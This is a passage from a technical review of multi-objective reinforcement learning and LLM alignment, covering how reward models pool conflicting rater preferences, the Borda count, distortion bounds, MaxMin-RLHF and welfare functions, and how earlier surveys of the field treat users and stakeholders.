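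They compared this training with the older practice of teaching a model when to refuse, using two otherwise matched models and about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method's answers were safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe when the request was plainly malicious. Its safe answers were also more helpful.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses points instead of a product. On a harmful prompt, a safe answer earns up to 1.5 points. On a merely sensitive prompt, safety earns up to 0.5 and answering instead of refusing earns 1.0, so answering has twice the weight of safety.

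### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Developers can pool all the comparisons and train one reward model instead of separate ones. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effects of pooling with a public dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They tested the resulting reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

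| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, pooled, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the researchers trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, then judged the answer by the bottom of that range. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it receives a low score even though nobody recorded which criterion each rater had applied.

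Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information *hidden context*. It can be the criterion behind a choice or the identity of the rater, so their main theorem applies to both readings of the reward vector. It says that a pooled reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer wins against the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the model fits the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share:

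Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count always has a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Adding a losing answer can change the winner under the Borda count. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y, so X scores higher. Now suppose the raters also compare Z, a slightly worse copy of Y. The majority ranks the answers X, Y, Z, and the minority ranks them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of the time against each rival, for an average of 60%. Y wins 40% of the time against X and 100% of the time against Z, for an average of 70%, so Y now scores higher.

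This violates Arrow's independence condition, and Halpern and colleagues consider it a practical problem because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the majority pretends to like Y least, Y's average falls to 40% and X wins again.

Pooling also discards how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Suppose that 80% of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Mentioning the grants lowers the welfare of each of these users by 1 point and raises that of each other user by 10 points. Average welfare rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but answers that mention the grants lose 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants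 out.

A reward model can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Such a model has to use the same weights for every answer, so fitting the other comparisons can outweigh fitting the unanimous one.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average welfare such methods can lose. Their measure, *distortion*, is the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), so a larger β means more consistent choices. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

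(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. In that worst case, users get only about 40% of the welfare they could have had.

*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches this limit when data are plentiful. It uses no reward model and trains the language model toward a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. In the example with X, Y and Z, that means always giving X. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least twice as bad, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with β or without bound.

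### A separate reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, kept a separate reward for each group of raters and maximised the minimum. The method works even if nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, although the developers must choose the number of groups:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own raters' choices, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
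3. Find the group whose average reward under the current language model is lowest.
4. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, and return to step 3.

In a small experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for simulated readers, 80% of whom preferred positive reviews and 20% short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The researchers created the preferences with a sentiment classifier and a length rule, so the same experiment could equally represent one reader who wants reviews to be both positive and short.

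A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. The table shows results for the first pair. An answer wins if it beats one from the original model, judged by a group's preferences.

| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Wins, majority | Wins, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal groups | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
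| One reward, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

With ten majority raters for each minority rater, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing. MaxMin-RLHF did much better for the minority without doing visibly worse for the majority. In the other two pairs, its win rates for the minority were 56.0% and 55.6%, compared with 46.0% and 45.0% for a single reward at the 10-to-1 ratio.

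The evidence is weaker than these gaps suggest. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers, and there were only 50 test prompts, so a difference of two percentage points is about one prompt. The groups in the MaxMin-RLHF setup were the same size, so the first row is the closest comparison. Compared with that row, the second group gained eight points in the first pair but only two or three in the others. *MPO* (2025) adds that the method is resource-intensive because it needs several reward models, and that balancing them can make training unstable.

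Maximising the minimum also requires comparing levels of reward between groups, but raters' choices only provide information about differences in reward between answers. Adding 100 to every score in one group's reward model would not change any predicted choice, but that group would probably never count as the worst off. The policy therefore depends on a constant that can't be determined from the raters' choices.

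Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this problem in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, their paper on training with welfare functions. They add a fixed constant to every reward to keep all values positive, and note that a different constant may lead to a different policy. This is the benchmark problem again. In the van example, adding 20 to every score changes the plan with the highest Nash product from D to A or B. As the constant grows, maximising the Nash product becomes more like maximising the sum.

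Zhong and colleagues assume that developers know which *party*, a person or group, made each comparison. In their motivating example, half of the population values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Each option wins half of its pooled comparisons, so a single reward model cannot identify the middle option as the compromise. With a separate reward for each half, maximizing either the minimum or the Nash product selects the middle option, but maximizing the average does not, because all three options average ½.

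Their method estimates all the parties' rewards together. It assumes that the rewards depend on a few shared features, which each party weights in its own way, so comparisons from one party help to identify the features for all. It then calculates each policy's welfare under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data, and picks the policy with the highest welfare. The researchers proved error bounds that shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per party. The bounds have the same form for the average, the Nash product and the minimum, so the amount of data needed gives little reason to prefer one of these welfare functions to another.

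Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible answers to each, but not on an actual language model. It came closer to the best Nash welfare than a method that estimated each party's reward separately. Methods that pooled the comparisons still fell far short, even with 3,000 or more comparisons from each party. The guarantees assume honest raters, and Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that parties can gain by misreporting their preferences.

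Without party labels, developers who want to avoid polarising answers need more than one comparison from each rater. If everyone is indifferent between two answers, or if half strongly prefer one and half the other, each answer wins 50% of single comparisons, so developers can't tell the two populations apart. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to distinguish them under mild conditions.

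Welfare functions can also guide the collection of feedback. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a family of them to decide whose preferences to sample on a limited budget, with weights that can give some groups priority. It proves that these weights do not change the best allocation once the welfare function is close enough to the minimum function.

The strongest recent guarantee for groups comes from giving them different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to a chatbot that receives each user's group memberships as input. Its algorithm achieves the optimal distortion limit of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even when the groups overlap, and the data it needs grow only logarithmically with the number of groups. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated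 comparison per person, the worst-served group got about 93% of the welfare that its own best fixed mixture of coffees would have given it (an average distortion of 1.08). Under ordinary Nash learning, the worst-served group got about 78% (an average distortion of 1.28).

### Whose objective is harmlessness?

Helpfulness mostly concerns the user, but anyone can be harmed. Yuan and colleagues worry that users may "harm themselves, others, or society", and their safety score covers all three. So whether the harmlessness objective represents a criterion or other people's welfare depends on the request.

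When a user asks how long they can safely fast, the risk is their own. Harmlessness is one of the user's own criteria in this case, and there is a good case for letting a competent adult choose its weight, for example by setting λ in a rewarded soup. A developer might still set a minimum weight to protect children or people in a crisis, but that would limit users' choices for their own sake.

If a user asks a model for a stranger's home address, the user gets the benefit and the stranger bears the risk. The weight on harmlessness then sets a trade-off between people, and the user has no right to choose it alone. Pareto optimality doesn't protect the stranger, because a model trained with a weight of 0.99 on helpfulness and 0.01 on harmlessness is also Pareto-optimal. Someone with a mandate has to set the weight or impose a limit. At present, the company that trains the model usually does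 this through a safety policy like OpenAI's.

With a single harmlessness score, both cases share one weight. A user who lowers that weight to get franker advice about fasting also weakens the protection of strangers. Developers could avoid this by scoring risks to the user and risks to others separately, and letting users adjust only the weight on the first.

Multiplying helpfulness by safety protects third parties better than a weighted sum does, but only within a single answer, because training still maximises the average reward over many answers. Suppose one model has a reward of 0.9 on 99% of prompts and commits a severe violation, with a reward of 0, on the rest. Another is always safe and has a reward of 0.85. The first has the higher average, 0.891, although its violations harm people other than the users who benefit. A low enough limit on the frequency of severe violations would rule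 out the first model.

The people at risk may also have little say in what counts as harmful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) discusses the work of hate speech researchers who argued in 2023 that a majority vote can be systematically wrong when the group a statement targets is a minority of the raters. They recovered the missing information by modelling the target group's ratings separately. A welfare function over all raters might not solve this problem, because it would count the annoyance of people who want fewer restrictions alongside the injury to the people targeted.

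Developers also cannot settle such conflicts by giving each group the answers it prefers, as Brodkey and colleagues do with coffee. A group that wanted help harassing its neighbours would get it, and the neighbours' preferences would affect only the answers the neighbours received.

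## How surveys have described the field

Most surveys of MORL predate the work on language models. They classify problems and algorithms in detail, but of the five main surveys, only the one on multi-agent systems includes whose utility counts in its classification. Newcomers still learn the field from these surveys. In 2026, Vamplew and Foale cited three of the five, and *It's a matter of timescale* cited two.

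### Five surveys from 2013 to 2024

Roijers and colleagues published their survey of planning and learning algorithms in 2013. (Years in this section refer to journal publication, not preprint release.) They found a growing but fragmented literature in which researchers seldom stated their assumptions about utility or permitted policies, and few explained when a problem needed a multiobjective method. To fix this, they proposed a taxonomy of six kinds of problem. When they sorted the literature by it, they found little work in some areas. Few learning methods built a model of the environment, and few researchers had tried evolutionary algorithms, although these keep a population of policies and so suit the search for a Pareto front.

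The survey also covers a translation that White and Kim proposed in 1980. If utility is linear, a planner can treat the weights as probabilities, as if only one objective mattered and the agent never learned which. The planner can then use methods for *partially observable* MDPs, in which an agent cannot see the whole state. With weights of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on energy saving, the van's owner plans as if there were a 70% chance that only speed mattered. If the entries stand for villages, the dispatcher plans as if there were a 70% chance of living in the first one. Harsanyi had used this idea in 1953, with an equal chance of being each person, to argue for adding up people's utilities, but Roijers and colleagues discuss the translation only as a computational method.

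Liu, Xu and Hu (2015), in *Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, begin by observing that most learning algorithms pursue one long-term objective while many real systems have several. They describe the basic architecture, the simplest solutions, representative algorithms and recent research. They also relate the field to multiobjective optimisation, hierarchical learning (which splits a task into subtasks) and multi-agent learning. Roijers and colleagues cite this survey as an example of the axiomatic approach, which takes the Pareto front as the solution from the outset, whereas their own survey defines a solution differently.

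In 2020, Rădulescu and colleagues reviewed problems with several agents. They observed that most multi-agent systems optimise a single objective, and that researchers had paid little attention to the difference between SER and ESR when several agents act. Their survey starts from the execution phase, when the agents carry out their policies and users get their utility, and works back to what an algorithm should look for. This may be a coverage set, an equilibrium or a set of payments that gives people a reason to be honest, depending on how rewards and utilities are distributed.

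Hayes and colleagues wrote their 2022 guide for practitioners and researchers new to multiobjective problems, and they recommend the 2013 survey as more technical further reading. They criticise the way engineers usually write a single reward, train an agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the reward until the result seems acceptable. One team controlled a clutch this way and got acceptable results, but a later study that tried several utility functions found better policies. A single reward also makes behaviour hard to explain. If a robot breaks a vase, a scalar estimate may show only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. Separate estimates for each objective could show that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%, and the owner could then decide whether that risk was acceptable.

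The surveys by Roijers et al., Rădulescu et al. and Hayes et al. share authors, including Roijers, which helps explain why all three take the utility-based approach.

### Classifying algorithms by decomposition

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2024) classifies algorithms rather than problems. Decomposition means splitting a multiobjective problem into several single-objective ones, typically one for each set of weights. Researchers in multiobjective optimisation had long used it, and many MORL methods borrow from their work. Felten and colleagues found that no existing classification covered ideas from both reinforcement learning and multiobjective optimisation, which made it hard to classify new methods.

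One taxonomy describes an algorithm by two groups of choices. The choices from optimisation include the scalarization function, how the algorithm picks weights, and whether the subproblems share information. Those from reinforcement learning include how an agent stores its estimates, updates them and reuses experience.

Algorithms that look unrelated then become variations on one design. Shah and Jeewa's outer loop fixes 11 weights in advance and solves each subproblem separately. PGMORL chooses its weights during training. According to *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), PGMORL fits a model that predicts the returns from given weights, then picks weights that should improve both the hypervolume and the diversity of the set. The envelope method shares one network among all the subproblems, so the agent can use what it learns on one to help solve the others.

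The taxonomy applies equally to objectives that are criteria and objectives that are people's welfare. Under it, the GGF would be just another scalarization function, with no indication that it is a judgement about fairness between people.

### Newer reviews

The reviews of 2025 cover narrower areas. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* treats MORL briefly, as one application of methods for training neural networks on several objectives. Two others deal with language models. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, sorts the methods into four categories, one of which covers methods that split a single reward into parts people can interpret. The objectives are qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language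 Model Optimization*, compare MORL methods and conclude that the field needs efficient, flexible methods that allow personalisation. Personalisation gives each user a separate trade-off, so it does not address how users who differ should share one policy.

*A Review of Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Vision-Based Systems* draws on 90 studies of smart cities from 2019 to 2024. Its subjects include traffic, public safety and energy, where one decision usually affects many people.

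### Where users and stakeholders appear

Roijers and colleagues mostly write about one user, but they allow the designer to be "a committee or legislative body" whose members have different preferences. The members receive a set of policies and select one. The survey does not cover how they should settle their disagreement.

People's welfare also appears in the survey's applications, often as one criterion among several. One cloud computing system has three objectives: responsiveness, machine use and fairness among classes of user. A motorway system balances throughput against equity. In both, fairness is one entry of the reward vector, and the operator decides how much of it to trade for the other objectives.

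In the van example, let the first entry be the total service and the second be minus the gap between the villages. Plans A and B become (10, −10), C becomes (8, 0) and D becomes (9, −3). If w is the weight on total service, the best plan is C when w is below 3/4, D when it is between 3/4 and 7/8, and A or B when it is above 7/8. Linear weights can now select the balanced plans, which they could not do when each village had its own entry. But if w is below 1/2, the weighted sum ranks service levels of (4, 4) above (6, 4), which violates the efficiency requirement because the second is better for one village and no worse for the other.

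The survey mentions fairness between objectives only once in its discussion of theory, when it describes Lorenz dominance as a way to get a smaller solution set. Roijers and colleagues call the underlying assumption, in effect the Pigou-Dalton principle, a strong one. It is strong when the objectives are speed and energy saving, but when they are the welfare of two villages with equal claims, it is close to the minimum that most theories of fairness require.

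The choice between SER and ESR also depends on whether a policy serves one person or several. Roijers and colleagues recommend SER when one user runs a policy many times, and ESR when each run serves a different user. Their example is a system that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects, and the next patient no relief and no side effects. Its average results may look excellent even though it treats both patients badly.

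Liu and colleagues mention neither users nor fairness in their abstract or keywords. Rădulescu and colleagues give users the largest role, because each agent in their scheme acts for one or more of them and a designer may seek the best outcome for everybody. For a single agent or a fully cooperative team, however, they say the usual assumption is that one utility function covers the preferences of "the users", in the plural.

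In the guide by Hayes and colleagues, the stakeholders in the reservoir example are at first farmers downstream and people on the shore. A few pages later, a local council or government chooses for them. The formal definitions then have one utility function, which belongs to "the user", and the five-step procedure starts with gathering information about that user's utility. The procedure has no step for establishing who the user is or what entitles them to decide for the others.

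The guide's detailed example, a reservoir problem, involves only one decision-maker, who has two objectives, avoiding floods and meeting the demand for water. The researchers trained a multiobjective evolutionary method once and compared it with 30 runs of a single-objective version, each with different linear weights. The 30 runs mostly ended at nearly the same trade-off, while the multiobjective method found a wide range. In one iteration, the expected utility of its policies almost doubled while their hypervolume rose by only 30%, which supports the guide's case for measuring utility directly. But that utility was calculated for one imaginary decision-maker with random linear weights.

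The guide mentions the multiuser reading in a paragraph on fairness. Each objective may correspond to one stakeholder's desires, or stakeholders may have different preferences over shared objectives, so the agent must balance their utilities. This covers both the short vector, with one entry per village, and the two-stage calculation for flour and firewood. The paragraph refers readers to other work for methods. A reader of the whole guide would probably conclude that the user's utility is what counts, and that other people's welfare matters when the user is altruistic or the application demands fairness.

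### Reviews from the fairness side

In a short overview connecting multiobjective and preference-based decision-making, Weng (2017) states more plainly than any of the five surveys that an objective can be another agent's payoff. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) reviewed MORL from an ethical perspective because, they wrote, no survey covered that perspective. This is accurate only if they meant a survey devoted to ethics, since Hayes and colleagues had already given a few paragraphs to safety, explanation and fairness.

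The two literatures cite each other, mainly for algorithms. Roijers and colleagues cite the work of Perny, Weng and others on Lorenz dominance. Hayes and colleagues cite the 2020 paper by Siddique, Weng and Zimmer as a reason to avoid scalar rewards, as an example of fairness to stakeholders and as a method for learning a single policy. In the other direction, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* builds on the envelope method and discusses Pareto Q-learning, but its related-work section cites none of the five surveys. The paper traces its idea of fairness to theories of distributive justice such as John Rawls's.

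This separation causes practical problems. The same section describes Fan and colleagues as maximising Nash welfare under SER, although they chose ESR and gave reasons for it. A reader relying on this would expect a policy that makes people's expected returns fair, but the policy is designed for fairness in the returns they actually receive. The guide's use of "fair" can also mislead readers, because it refers to an algorithm that spreads its choices evenly over the Pareto-optimal actions and does not consider anyone's welfare.

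### Which survey to read

| Question | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Which set of policies does a problem call for? | Roijers and colleagues |
| How does one set up a multiobjective project and evaluate the results? | Hayes and colleagues |
| What changes when several agents act, each with its own utility function? | Rădulescu and colleagues |
| How do algorithms for finding many trade-offs differ? | Felten and colleagues |
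| How does MORL relate to hierarchical learning and multiobjective optimisation? | Liu and colleagues |
| What can an entry of the reward vector stand for? | Weng's 2017 paper |
| What have researchers done on learning fair policies? | The related work in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* |
| Which ethical questions does MORL raise? | Deschamps and colleagues |
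| Which methods exist for language models? | Paunova, then Kong and colleagues |

### Gaps that later work has filled

In 2013, Roijers and colleagues knew of no method that learned a Pareto set with value functions. Pareto Q-learning followed a year later. Such table-based methods worked only for tasks that end, and d'Almeida and Mosse set out to remove that limit in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons* (2026).

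Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on MOMDPs that used ESR. Hayes and colleagues later listed a 2018 method that adjusts a policy using the utility of whole runs, and a tree search from 2021. Work on distributional dominance has since defined coverage sets for ESR. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns several ESR policies at once. On MO-Gymnasium problems, the algorithm found better policies than existing methods while interacting less with the environment. It needs a list of scalarization functions in advance, so a planner could give it several welfare functions to compare, but it does not cover every function in a family.

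Rădulescu and colleagues soon began to fill the gap they had identified in research on problems with several agents. They later showed that the choice between SER and ESR affects a game's equilibria and, in some cases, whether a stable solution exists.

The 2013 survey found no MORL method that let users revise their preferences during learning. In *Q-steering*, which Vamplew and others developed from 2015, the user sets a target for the average reward vector, sees what the agent's basic policies achieve and can then move the target. The agent adapts immediately by changing how it mixes those policies. Later methods ask users to compare outcomes, selecting the comparisons that will reveal the most about the users' utility.

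The number of undominated policies typically grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and the 2013 survey warned that existing methods might not handle this growth. In 2022, Hayes and colleagues still found very little work on the problem, although one study had dealt with 11 objectives in traffic regulation. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shortens the reward vector, which is reasonable for criteria that rise and fall together. If each entry is a person's welfare, a shorter vector may combine one person's loss with others' gains, so a planner would have to check each person's result separately.

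The gap in research on models of the environment has narrowed less. An agent with an accurate model can work out a policy for any utility function without further experience, so models should be especially useful when preferences are unknown. By 2022 there were model-based methods for deterministic environments and for linear utility, but Hayes and colleagues still found surprisingly little research on the subject.

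Hayes and colleagues criticized most benchmark problems as too simple and suggested giving existing single-reward problems several rewards. MO-Gymnasium has since provided a common collection. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) added problems whose settings researchers can vary, to test whether an agent can handle conditions it did not train on.

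Real data remain harder to get. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an authority that wants its traffic lights to reduce travel time, emissions and discomfort. It needs trip records from drivers and passengers, its own traffic counts, and emission figures from car manufacturers, and these may be private or incompatible. To treat people fairly as well, the authority would need to know who waits and who breathes the fumes, which it cannot learn from city-wide averages.
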